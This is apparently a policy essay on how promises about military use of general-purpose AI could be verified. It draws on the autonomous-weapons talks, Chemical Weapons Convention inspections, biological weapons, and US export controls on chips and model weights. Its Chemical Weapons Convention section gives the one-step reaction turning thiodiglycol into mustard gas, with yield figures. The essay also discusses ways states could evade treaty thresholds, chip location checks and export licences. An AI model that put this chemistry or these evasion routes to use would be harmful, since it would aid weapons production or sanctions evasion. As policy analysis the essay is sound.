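The convention decides by consensus, so a majority of that size cannot carry a decision. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group will instead work out an instrument during 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing laws of war cover autonomous weapons, and its procedural objections forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026).

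The Swiss foreign ministry called the result a significant step forward, in a press release that appears in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots, which had counted 98 states as supporting such rules or open to negotiating them, was also disappointed. The new mandate is a small advance on the previous one. The experts are now to write an instrument and not just elements of one, but its legal force is still undecided. Reuters also mentions observers who want states to consider a separate process outside the convention, where no single member could block a text. The leading military powers might well stay away from such a process, and they would then not be bound by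 its outcome.

Even a binding protocol on autonomous weapons would not cover most military uses of general-purpose models. A model that ranks targets for an officer who then orders the strike is not an autonomous weapon under the UN's definition, and a planning assistant is even less like one. The disputes at the Geneva talks that Jurist and Reuters describe were about legal force, deadlines and procedure, so the talks offer little guidance on inspection.

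### A hypothetical agreement

A stricter and more definite agreement than the one from Shenzhen makes it easier to see what inspectors could do. Suppose two rival states, A and B, promise that no general-purpose model may start an attack without a person's approval. Each state runs one model, with the same weights for all users, on 100,000 AI chips in commercial data centres for civilians and another 2,000 chips on a classified network for the armed forces. Each state inspects the other. Their positions are the same, so we follow only B's inspectors in A.

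The terms need definitions, which Bessent did not give in his remarks. An attack is any use of a physical weapon against a target, from one drone strike to a salvo of missiles. This agreement leaves out cyber attacks because they would need their own definition. A model starts an attack if its output releases the weapon. Approval means that an officer with the authority to order the attack has seen the target and the proposed weapon, and has agreed before the release. Models may still summarise intelligence, draft plans and rank targets, so most of what armed forces do with them stays legal.

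A then makes its declaration. It lists the sites of all 102,000 chips, the fingerprint of the model, and every military system that can send a firing order, and it states that none of these systems will fire on a model's output until an officer has approved. If A wants to cheat, it has several options:

- It can connect the model on its 2,000 declared military chips directly to the weapons.
- It can send requests from a command post to the civilian chips, which run the same model.
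- It can copy the weights to machines that it hasn't declared.
- It can keep an approving officer in place but send so many targets that the officer agrees to everything.

The last option might not even violate the agreement's wording, depending on how long an officer must look at a target to have "seen" it.

None of these options requires much computing power. As a rough illustration, if a server with eight chips produces 8,000 fragments of text per second and a decision to attack takes 100,000 fragments of reasoning, that server could make about 6,900 such decisions a day. So A could break the agreement on a large scale with less than 0.01 per cent of its chips, and capping the armed forces at 2,000 chips would not prevent this.

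B may therefore ask for extra limits that are easier to check than the promise itself, much as negotiators in 1972 counted silos. The most obvious is a location limit, which would bar any machine that runs a general-purpose model from connecting directly to a system that can fire a weapon. Inspectors could look for a physical connection, such as a cable or a network link, but a model's output can also reach a launcher through several ordinary computers. The armed forces would also lose some useful software, such as a model that reads a launcher's fault reports and orders spare parts.

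## Banning a purpose: the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a large-scale precedent for verifying a ban that depends on purpose. It binds 193 states, whose chemical industries routinely trade many of the ingredients of poison gas. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check that these ingredients go into peaceful products such as inks, pesticides and medicines.

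### The general purpose criterion

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention defined a chemical weapon mainly by what its owner intends to do with it. They did so because a simple list of banned chemicals would have had to either outlaw chlorine, which waterworks use to disinfect drinking water, or leave armies free to kill soldiers with it, as happened at Ypres in 1915. Chemists could also have evaded the list by inventing new ones. In the OPCW's published text, Article II counts any toxic chemical or precursor (an ingredient for making one) as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only if "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion.

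The permitted purposes are broad and include industry, farming, research and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military purposes that don't use toxicity as a method of warfare. For example, armies may keep rocket fuels that are very poisonous.

Any owner can claim a peaceful purpose, but the convention's wording on types and quantities lets inspectors check whether the chemicals it holds fit that claim. Doctors treat some cancers with nitrogen mustard, a close relative of mustard gas, so a hospital may keep a few grams. A 200-litre drum would be far more than a hospital needs for treatment, and any amount in an artillery shell would be prohibited.

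The rule also covers substances the drafters never considered. In February 2026, five European governments concluded that epibatidine, a toxin from a South American frog, had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Epibatidine is not on any of the treaty's lists. Chemists began synthesising it in the 1990s in the search for painkillers, but gave up because a safe dose was too hard to control. Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's director-general, replied that any use of a toxic chemical to kill or harm people falls under Article II, whatever the chemical's origin. He repeated this to member states in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

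### Three schedules and everything else

The treaty's lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine what companies must report and where inspectors go, but they don't define what the treaty bans. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with a history as weapons and hardly any other use. The chemicals on Schedule 2 have modest commercial uses, and industry makes those on Schedule 3 in bulk. A further category covers plants that make other organic chemicals, because a state could convert some of these plants to make weapons.

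| | Examples | A site must report above | Inspectors may visit above | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | 100 grams a year, for most research and medical laboratories | Any declared facility | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, the incapacitating agent BZ | 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Ten times those amounts | 49 |
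| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide, chloropicrin | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | Thousands of ordinary products | 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes of a single chemical that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes a year | 130 |

The threshold is lower for chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine because the best-known agents contain these elements. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulphur. Each state may also hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medicine or protection.

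The inspection figures come from Arias's statement to the Executive Council. They add up to 200 inspections in 39 states, and the OPCW planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. About 4,000 plants in the last category are large enough to inspect, so at the 2025 rate an average plant would see inspectors about once in 30 years. If the choice were purely random, a given plant would have a little over a one in four chance of a visit in ten years. (The OPCW weights the choice by region and by what it knows about the plant, so the real chances vary.)

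Chlorine isn't on any of the treaty's schedules and isn't an organic chemical, so plants don't have to report making it. A state that fills bombs with chlorine is breaking the treaty, but routine inspections wouldn't reveal where it got the gas.

### Ink solvent and mustard gas

Thiodiglycol is a syrupy liquid that manufacturers use as a solvent in ballpoint-pen ink and textile dyes. With hydrochloric acid it turns into mustard gas in one step:

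S(CH₂CH₂OH)₂ + 2 HCl → S(CH₂CH₂Cl)₂ + 2 H₂O

A tonne of the solvent thiodiglycol yields up to 1.3 tonnes of mustard gas, because their molecular weights are 122 and 159 respectively.

Suppose an ink factory buys 60 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year. This is above the one-tonne reporting threshold, so the firm sends a national authority its planned amounts before each year starts and the actual amounts after it ends. The authority passes these figures to The Hague. The factory is also above the ten-tonne inspection threshold, so inspectors may arrive on 48 hours' notice and stay for up to four days.

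The inspectors read the purchase records, walk through the plant and measure the tanks. The factory began the year with 4 tonnes of thiodiglycol, bought 60 and has 6 left, so it used 58. It sold 500 tonnes of ink containing 10 per cent thiodiglycol, which accounts for 50. The other 8 tonnes are unaccounted for, enough to make about 10 tonnes of mustard gas. The cause could be a leak, a faulty gauge or a sloppy record of the recipe. Still, the managers have a specific number to explain, and the inspectors can look for traces of mustard gas and for equipment that an ink maker doesn't need.

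The treaty's definitions also help distinguish lawful uses from weapons production. Article II defines "processing" as a physical step that does not turn a chemical into another, such as mixing a solvent into ink. "Consumption" means converting it into another chemical, as making mustard gas requires. Some lawful products also involve consumption, but an ink factory that reported consumption would raise questions.

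A cheat could stay below the reporting thresholds by spreading the chemical across many firms. Fifty small firms that each use 0.9 tonnes would hold 45 tonnes in total, and none would have to report. The state must also declare its total imports and exports of each Schedule 2 chemical, and the countries that sold it the solvent declare their own figures, so the total might still reveal the scheme. But these checks depend on governments being able to make companies report. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025), Arias counted 62 member states with incomplete or no laws for carrying out the treaty.

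### What inspectors may see

At a Schedule 2 plant, inspectors check that nobody has diverted the chemical. At Schedule 3 plants and ordinary organic plants, they only compare the site with its declaration and confirm that it has no Schedule 1 chemicals. These visits last at most a day and follow five days' notice.

In most inspections, the inspectors review documents, talk to staff and look around the plant. Only six of the 200 inspections in 2025 were for sampling. In these, the plant's staff take a sample while the inspectors watch, and the inspectors run it through an instrument that separates the mixture and identifies each molecule by the weights of its fragments. The software can compare the results with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty and hide everything else. This lets a company show that it isn't making sarin without revealing its actual products.

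The treaty provides challenge inspections for suspicions that routine visits can't settle. Any member may demand one at any place on another member's territory, declared or not, and the other state has no right to refuse. The 41-state Executive Council can stop a request only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

Short-notice inspections that a state could not refuse worried even the governments that backed them. George H. W. Bush, then the US vice-president, presented a draft treaty that included them in 1984. After the Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987, Western officials had to think seriously about letting foreign inspectors into their own secret buildings. The British government held practice inspections at its military sites, where staff tried to convince a visiting team that they had no chemical weapons without revealing anything else. By 1991 the United States itself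 was arguing for weaker rights of access.

The compromise in the final text was managed access, meaning inspection under agreed restrictions that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical analysis to the presence or absence of listed substances. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. In exchange, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion by other means.

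An AI treaty could hardly copy that list unchanged, because inspectors would be there to examine the computers themselves. The software that conceals irrelevant chemicals is a more promising precedent. A comparable tool for AI might let inspectors confirm that a machine runs the declared model without showing them anything else on it.

The timetable for challenge inspections would also need to change. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive and can then take up to 108 hours to let them past the site's perimeter, so five days can pass between notice and access. Inspectors may watch the exits in the meantime, which makes it hard to remove tonnes of nerve agent, and residues can persist in soil and concrete for years. The operator of a forbidden AI system could delete the weights and logs in minutes without moving anything through the exits.

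In almost three decades no state has publicly requested a challenge inspection. An accuser would have to reveal some of what it knows, would look foolish if the team found nothing, and might face a retaliatory request. The possibility of an inspection may deter some cheating, but no one can tell how much.

### Tear gas in the street and in the trench

Thiodiglycol, the ink solvent, has to be turned into a different substance before it is a weapon, but tear gas needs no conversion. Police forces around the world use CS, the most common type. The treaty permits this as law enforcement, but Article I forbids using CS or any other riot control agent as a method of warfare. The chemical is the same in both cases, so permitted and forbidden uses differ only in who uses it, where and against whom.

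Armies have a practical reason to want tear gas, because a substance that merely irritates a demonstrator's eyes can help kill soldiers in a trench. IDSA's *Chemical and Biological News* (2025) reprints a report on findings by Dutch military intelligence. According to the findings, Russian drones drop gas grenades into Ukrainian trenches and dugouts, and the soldiers run out and become easy targets for other drones or artillery.

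The OPCW has very little verification for this pair of uses. States must declare which riot control agents they hold, but they need not accept regular inspections of them. Arias told the members in November 2025 that his staff therefore cannot verify that states use these chemicals only for policing. Even a complete inventory would not help much, since a large police force has a good reason to keep a large stock. The types test is more useful here, because CS suits a police force in a hand-thrown canister but not in a mortar round.

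The better evidence comes from the battlefield. The OPCW made three technical visits to Ukraine and received grenade and soil samples that Ukrainian investigators had collected along the front. For each visit, two laboratories working separately found the tear gas CS. Arias said Ukraine had asked only for help identifying the chemicals. The OPCW did not establish who had used them, and Russia and Ukraine accuse each other. But a chemist can at least show that tear gas was in a trench, where it has no riot-control use.

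The Dutch also reported chloropicrin, which farmers use to fumigate soil and can kill in a closed space. Article II defines a riot control agent as a chemical that is on no schedule, and chloropicrin is on Schedule 3, so no government can defend it as tear gas. For other substances, the members have had to decide what counts as law enforcement. In 2021 they agreed that spraying fentanyl or similar drugs that act on the brain is not consistent with law enforcement under the treaty.

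General-purpose AI models are more like tear gas than thiodiglycol. The same model file serves civilian and military uses without conversion, and its owner has a lawful reason to keep it. The convention does not require routine inspections for tear gas.

### What the OPCW has caught and missed

The OPCW's biggest success has been overseeing the destruction of chemical weapons that states declared. Its inspectors watched the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the last declared stockpile was gone by July 2023. As far as the public record shows, none of its routine industry inspections has ever uncovered a weapons programme. The inspections may have deterred everyone, or cheats may have worked somewhere else.

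The known violators worked outside the sites they had declared. Syria joined the treaty in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed about 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared a stockpile, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities and of the chemicals Syria had shipped abroad. But the government continued to use chemical weapons. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) lists a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and a chlorine attack on Douma in 2018.

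The inspectors soon saw that Syria's declaration was unreliable, but they could not find the missing weapons while Bashar al-Assad's government was in power. From 2014 onwards they recorded gaps and contradictions in the declaration, which they grouped into 26 issues, and 19 were still open in May 2026. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) says that after 12 years the declaration "still cannot be considered as accurate and complete".

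After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the new government let the OPCW's teams in. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW now had information on more than 100 others. In May 2026 its inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of them, along with thousands of pages of documents. SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, says there were more than 70 bombs and rockets and that the sites also held ingredients for sarin. According to Flatoff, some of the rockets were the type that struck Ghouta.

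Even a cooperative government can lose track of suspicious items. After former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 suspicious cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, the OPCW asked the authorities to keep them in place. When inspectors arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials said somebody had taken them to a scrapyard a month earlier. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Flatoff's magazine that he doubts there will ever be a completely accurate declaration. Still, the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

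Arias described Assad's efforts to mislead the OPCW as unsuccessful. That is fair if it means the inspectors never certified a false declaration. But Assad kept the weapons, and the penalties came late and mostly from outside the OPCW. Its members suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation in 2021, and the United States carried out air strikes after the attacks at Khan Shaykhun and Douma. As with the intermediate-range missile ban, verification led to a correct judgement but enforcement largely failed.

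Libya also declared only part of its stockpile after joining the convention in 2004. A new government revealed a hidden stock of mustard gas, some of it in artillery shells, after Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017. In March 2018, a nerve agent that Russia had never declared poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury. Britain held the Russian state responsible, but Russia denies responsibility.

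Inspection also costs money that the members don't always pay. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual €83 million budget, largely because of unpaid US contributions. Its new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, planned to pause operations in December. The full budget would buy perhaps two or three thousand advanced AI chips.

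### The treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 contains a similar test of purpose, types and quantities, but it has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then built a secret biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people and lasted into the 1990s.

From 1995 to 2001, members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the measures would not catch a determined cheat and would put American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. The talks worked by consensus, so the rejection ended them. Several other states also had objections, particularly about export controls, and the protocol might have failed anyway.

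The American argument had a strong technical basis. A chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material, but a few bacteria in a vial can grow into a large batch within days or weeks, so a state can destroy its stock before an inspection and regrow it afterwards. Inspectors would therefore learn nothing from a material balance like the one at the ink factory. Fermenters used for weapons also look much like those in a vaccine plant, and a positive sample may have an innocent source, since anthrax, for example, occurs naturally in soil.

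The amount of material a useful weapon takes probably helps to explain why only chemical weapons got inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe give chemical and biological technology the same scores, but their two variables leave this amount out. Industry also made a difference. Chemical manufacturers helped to design the inspection rules and tested them in their own plants, while drug companies had far more valuable secrets and feared that inspections would expose them.

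### How far the comparison with AI holds

Negotiators could write a general purpose criterion for AI fairly easily. It might let armed forces run a general-purpose model only for permitted purposes, and only with computing power, data and connections consistent with those purposes. If state A from the earlier example declared that its 2,000 military chips were used only for logistics, B's inspectors could ask why live video from drones was arriving on the network. But the clause would be of little use unless B could check compliance, and chemicals are easier to check than models in at least three ways.

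**Copying.** When the 8 tonnes of thiodiglycol leave the ink factory, its stock falls by that amount, and turning them into mustard gas uses them up. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing. The vial of bacteria poses the same problem, but model weights are worse because copying them takes minutes and needs no nutrients.

A defender of the comparison can answer that the Chemical Weapons Convention never tried to control what people can copy. The German chemist Victor Meyer published a method for making mustard gas from thiodiglycol in 1886, and any good library has it. The OPCW monitors ingredients and factories. On this view, the weights correspond to the recipe and the chips to the factory, and nobody can copy a chip. Chip time is also used up, since an hour used for targeting can't be used for homework help, so compute accounting can stand in for a material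 balance. This is a good answer, and it makes AI easier to control than biology, because very few companies can make advanced chips while any brewery has fermenters. Its weakness is that chips can be switched between uses so quickly. An ink factory that switched to mustard gas would need new equipment and would be contaminated afterwards, whereas a chip can switch in a second and keeps no trace.

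The treaty's thresholds are based on quantity because a chemical attack on the scale of a war takes tonnes of agent. Routine verification largely excludes amounts as small as a gram, which can kill a person, so it did not protect Navalny or Skripal from poisoning. For AI, the closest equivalent to tonnage is computing power, but it is a poor measure of military effect. The eight-chip server from the earlier example could make thousands of attack decisions a day, and any threshold low enough to cover it would also cover every small company that runs its own model.

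But some military uses do need a lot of computing, such as training a new leading model, serving a force of a million people, or analysing video from thousands of drones at once. States could follow the drafters of the chemical treaty, who set their thresholds to catch arsenals and accepted that small amounts would be missed. This works if the worrying use is a large one, but not for the promise that A and B made, which a single server could break.

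The chemical ban covers every use of poison as a weapon, so an inspector who finds a sarin shell doesn't need to know which unit owns it or what the orders were. Most proposed limits on military AI permit some military uses and forbid others, so finding a model on an army's network doesn't prove a violation. In the example, A is allowed to use its model to rank targets, which makes the drone video that looked suspicious under a logistics-only rule permissible.

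The tear gas rule shows that states can agree to allow one use of a thing and ban another, and it probably restrains some armies. But members accepted the rule without inspections of their stocks, and the evidence of violations comes from soil and spent grenades. A model's answer leaves no such physical evidence at the target, so the rule is a much better precedent for setting a legal limit on military AI than for verifying one.

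Negotiators could instead redraw the limit to resemble the ban on sarin shells, for example by forbidding any general-purpose model on the computers that transmit nuclear launch orders. The presence of a model file would then be the violation, and inspectors could ignore what anyone had typed into the model. Armed forces would lose some harmless uses on those computers, such as summarising maintenance reports, and the rule would not cover a strike that officers planned with a model on another network.

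## Export controls and the promise of civilian use

Trade officials were checking promises about use decades before the OPCW existed. When a foreign company wants to buy a dual-use machine, the exporting government often allows the sale only because the buyer has promised to use it for civilian purposes. Officials then have to check whether the buyer is keeping that promise, usually in a country that has no treaty obligation to help them.

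### Lists and end uses

An export control list defines goods by their technical properties. The US list, for example, covers data-centre chips according to their "total processing performance", which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800. That is above the main threshold of 4,800, set in 2023. An engineer can calculate the score from a data sheet without knowing who is buying the chip.

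End-use controls depend on the buyer and the purpose, and they can apply to unlisted goods. The usual international version is the catch-all control, which Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes as covering unlisted software and technical data if they are going to a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, or to a military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. American rules are broader and restrict sales to military and military-intelligence users in China, Russia and some other countries. The US government also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and institutes that need a licence for goods other buyers can get freely.

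A catch-all control resembles the general purpose criterion in the chemical weapons treaty, since both depend on intended use. But it relies heavily on the seller to identify a forbidden use. An exporter needs a licence if it knows about that use, has good reason to suspect it, or hears about it from the government. A company that asks its customers few questions will have fewer reasons to apply for a licence, although American law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

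### From the application to the site visit

Since November 2026, a US company has needed a licence to sell, say, 50 AI servers to a local data-centre operator in Malaysia. The company applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls dual-use exports, and names the goods, the buyer, any middlemen and the intended use. The buyer signs an end-user statement, in which it might promise to host software for Malaysian banks and not to resell the servers or give a military user access to them. Officials check the names against watch lists and intelligence reports, and occasionally visit the buyer before deciding. They can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions, such as a ban on moving the servers.

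After delivery, an analyst may select the shipment for a check. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which covers exports linked to Russia and Belarus, describes the process. The analyst notifies the foreign government or the company. An official, usually an export control officer, then visits the site to look for the goods and collect evidence, and a supervisor approves one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the buyer is using the goods as the licence requires, "unfavorable" means there are signs of a violation, and "unverified" means the official could not finish the check, perhaps because the buyer refused or had no office at its stated address. The analyst should put buyers rated unfavorable or unverified on a watch list, and an unfavorable rating should also lead to an investigation.

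In Malaysia, the officer could count the 50 servers and check their serial numbers against the shipping papers. It would be much harder to establish that the servers were running a bank's software last Tuesday, and the operator could give a different customer access the day after the visit.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never visits most buyers. According to its *Annual Report to Congress*, BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025 and completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries during the fiscal year, only 54 of them before shipment. For China and Hong Kong, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 post-shipment checks against 9.35 million exports over five years, or about one in 14,600. The audit describes this as "less than 1 percent", but the share is about 0.007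 percent.

That ratio makes the checking look worse than it is, because the 9.35 million appear to include every recorded export, even goods such as soya beans that need no inspection. A fairer comparison would count only sensitive shipments. But the analysts may not be choosing the right shipments to check. They search millions of shipping records largely by hand, which a senior official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack", and none of them had carried out a formal risk assessment.

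Foreign governments also affect how many checks take place. The number in China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal year 2022 to 238 the next year. In October 2022, the United States had announced that it would restrict exports to companies whose governments kept blocking checks. China also lifted its pandemic restrictions a few months later, so the threat may not explain the whole increase.

The State Department runs a similar programme for arms exports, called Blue Lantern. Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Blue Lantern End-Use Monitoring Report* gives its results for 2022, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements* those for 2025:

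| Checks (fiscal years) | Number | Favourable | Unfavourable | Could not complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, linked to Russia and Belarus, 2022–23 | 676 | 80% | 6% | 14% |
| State Department, arms exports, 2022 | 226 | 70% | 30% | included in unfavourable |
| State Department, arms exports, 2025 | over 350 | 73% | 27% | included in unfavourable |

An unfavourable rating in the arms programme rarely means that officials found the goods in the wrong hands. In 2025 the most common reason was a refusal to cooperate, with 55 cases. In another 20, officials could not confirm that the foreign party had ordered or received the goods, and in nine they could not confirm that the party existed. Officials documented no diversion in the 67 unfavourable checks of 2022, though they identified three unauthorised transfers. Favourable ratings are also hard to interpret. Officials pick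 shipments that look risky, so the sample doesn't represent all exports, and a buyer who cheats undetected also gets a favourable rating.

The bureau also has trouble following up on its checks. Of the 642 checks in China and Hong Kong, 99 were still open in its records when the auditors looked, and 23 of those had never taken place. In 13 cases, analysts had not put Chinese parties with bad results on the watch list. The bureau's software can't send reminders about overdue checks, so supervisors have to look through the checks one by one. *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, covers weapons that the US government itself supplies to other governments. It found that the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 possible violations and that the State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019.

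American officials have increasingly responded to doubtful promises by refusing the sale. In December 2023 a House committee said BIS was approving most requests to send controlled technology to Chinese companies, even though the buyers would probably break their commitments not to share it with the defence sector, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). BIS reports that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, compared with only 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. (These are the bureau's own figures, from a report that is eager to criticise the previous administration.)

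### Software, data and models

E-mailing a controlled file abroad is an export. Brockmann explains how the existing rules apply to AI. A government can control a program as "software" if it is on a list or was "specially designed or modified" to develop, produce or use a listed item. It can control information as "technology" if a listed item needs that information to reach its controlled performance. Both kinds of control normally exempt anything in the public domain.

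These tests give different results for different parts of an AI system. Basic learning algorithms will rarely qualify because they have so many uses. Training data may qualify once someone has selected and labelled it, because the labels show what the model is for. Brockmann notes that many arms makers collect their own data or commission a special dataset, which makes the military purpose easier to establish. A finished model can qualify if it enables a weapon to do something specific.

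A general-purpose model that a ministry uses unmodified will usually fail all of these tests, because nobody designed it for a weapon. Only the catch-all controls could then cover it, and they depend on what the exporter knows about the customer. Brockmann suggests that governments should say more clearly which uses of AI require a licence, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons. Clearer rules would help exporters who want to comply, but would not show them what a customer does with an ordinary model after the sale.

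Enforcement is also harder because no customs officer sees the file, so authorities have to audit companies and search their computers for traces of a transfer. In another report, the Commerce Department's inspector general judged the licensing process adequate but found that BIS had not minimised the risk of unauthorised releases of software and technology to China, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*.

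### The control on model weights

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration added model weights to the US export control list. The entry, 4E091, was part of the much larger AI Diffusion Rule and covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 16,000 of them would take about six months to reach the threshold.

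The threshold would have been hard to check. Officials can measure a chip's performance on the chip itself, but a weights file does not record how many operations were used to train the model. They would have relied on the developer's account or estimated the number from the model's size and the likely amount of training data.

Nobody enforced the rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, most of which was about to take effect. The text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed it. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the entry for model weights has gone. The United States therefore has no list-based control specifically on the weights of advanced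 models.

The end-use controls remain, and in June 2026 the government used them against a civilian product. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, because American law treats the release of controlled technology to them as a "deemed export". Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Dawn.

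Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not check each user's nationality in real time (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Civilians in Canada and the United States lost access because of what an intelligence officer might do with the same weights. On 26 June, after evaluating "diversion risks", the Commerce Department allowed a list of named organisations to use Mythos without a licence (letter quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Four days later it dropped the licence requirement altogether (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

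Whether such an order is lawful is still unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog discusses whether a company has exported anything when its model answers a question from abroad. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, adds that American courts might treat weights as protected speech, which would restrict any licensing system. Even with a secure legal basis, the order would not have checked how people used the model. It depended on who the users were rather than what they were doing, and Anthropic couldn't determine either.

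### Where AI chips go

Chips are easier to control than weights, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of its servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. BIS calls it the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. The charges are unproven, but they suggest the possible scale of smuggling. If an eight-chip AI server costs between $300,000 and $500,000, that sum would buy 40,000 to 67,000 chips, at least 20 times as many as the armed forces of state A declared in the earlier example.

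Other suspected diversions have been harder to resolve. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records on the Megaspeed case in Singapore, which involves Nvidia chips, to find out whether officials mishandled the investigation.

Location checks would let an exporter check roughly where a chip is without sending anyone to inspect it. The chip would hold a secret key. A server at a known place would send it a random number, the chip would sign the number with its key, and the server would measure how long the reply took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, a chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. Its owner could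 delay the reply but not speed it up, so could not make the chip look closer than it is. The method fails if somebody extracts the key and puts it in a device in Singapore.

The chips in use in 2024 had no such checks, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech*, which expected the checks to take a lot of money and time to develop. In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act to require location checks on controlled chips, and in December 2025 Nvidia announced location software that customers could choose to install. In June 2026 Congress was still debating other ways to protect the controls, including a bill described in Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026). The November 2026 rule relies on due diligence by data centres, foundries and exporters, which must investigate who owns and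 controls their customers.

A location check would have revealed that a server supposed to be in Malaysia was in Shenzhen, but it can't show who is using a server that never left Malaysia.

### Renting computers abroad

A Chinese company that can't import advanced chips can rent them in another country and use them over the internet. The chips stay where the licence says they should be, so a visiting officer would find nothing wrong. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted against this in November 2026, saying in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wants to bring controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments.

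Under the new rule, exporters need a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined performance score of 12 million, in one data centre or several linked ones. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers.

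The threshold makes sense if the aim is to stop Chinese companies from training leading models, which takes many thousands of chips. It does much less to limit military use of a finished model, which may need only a single server. Apparently, a customer could also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators without reaching the threshold at any of them.

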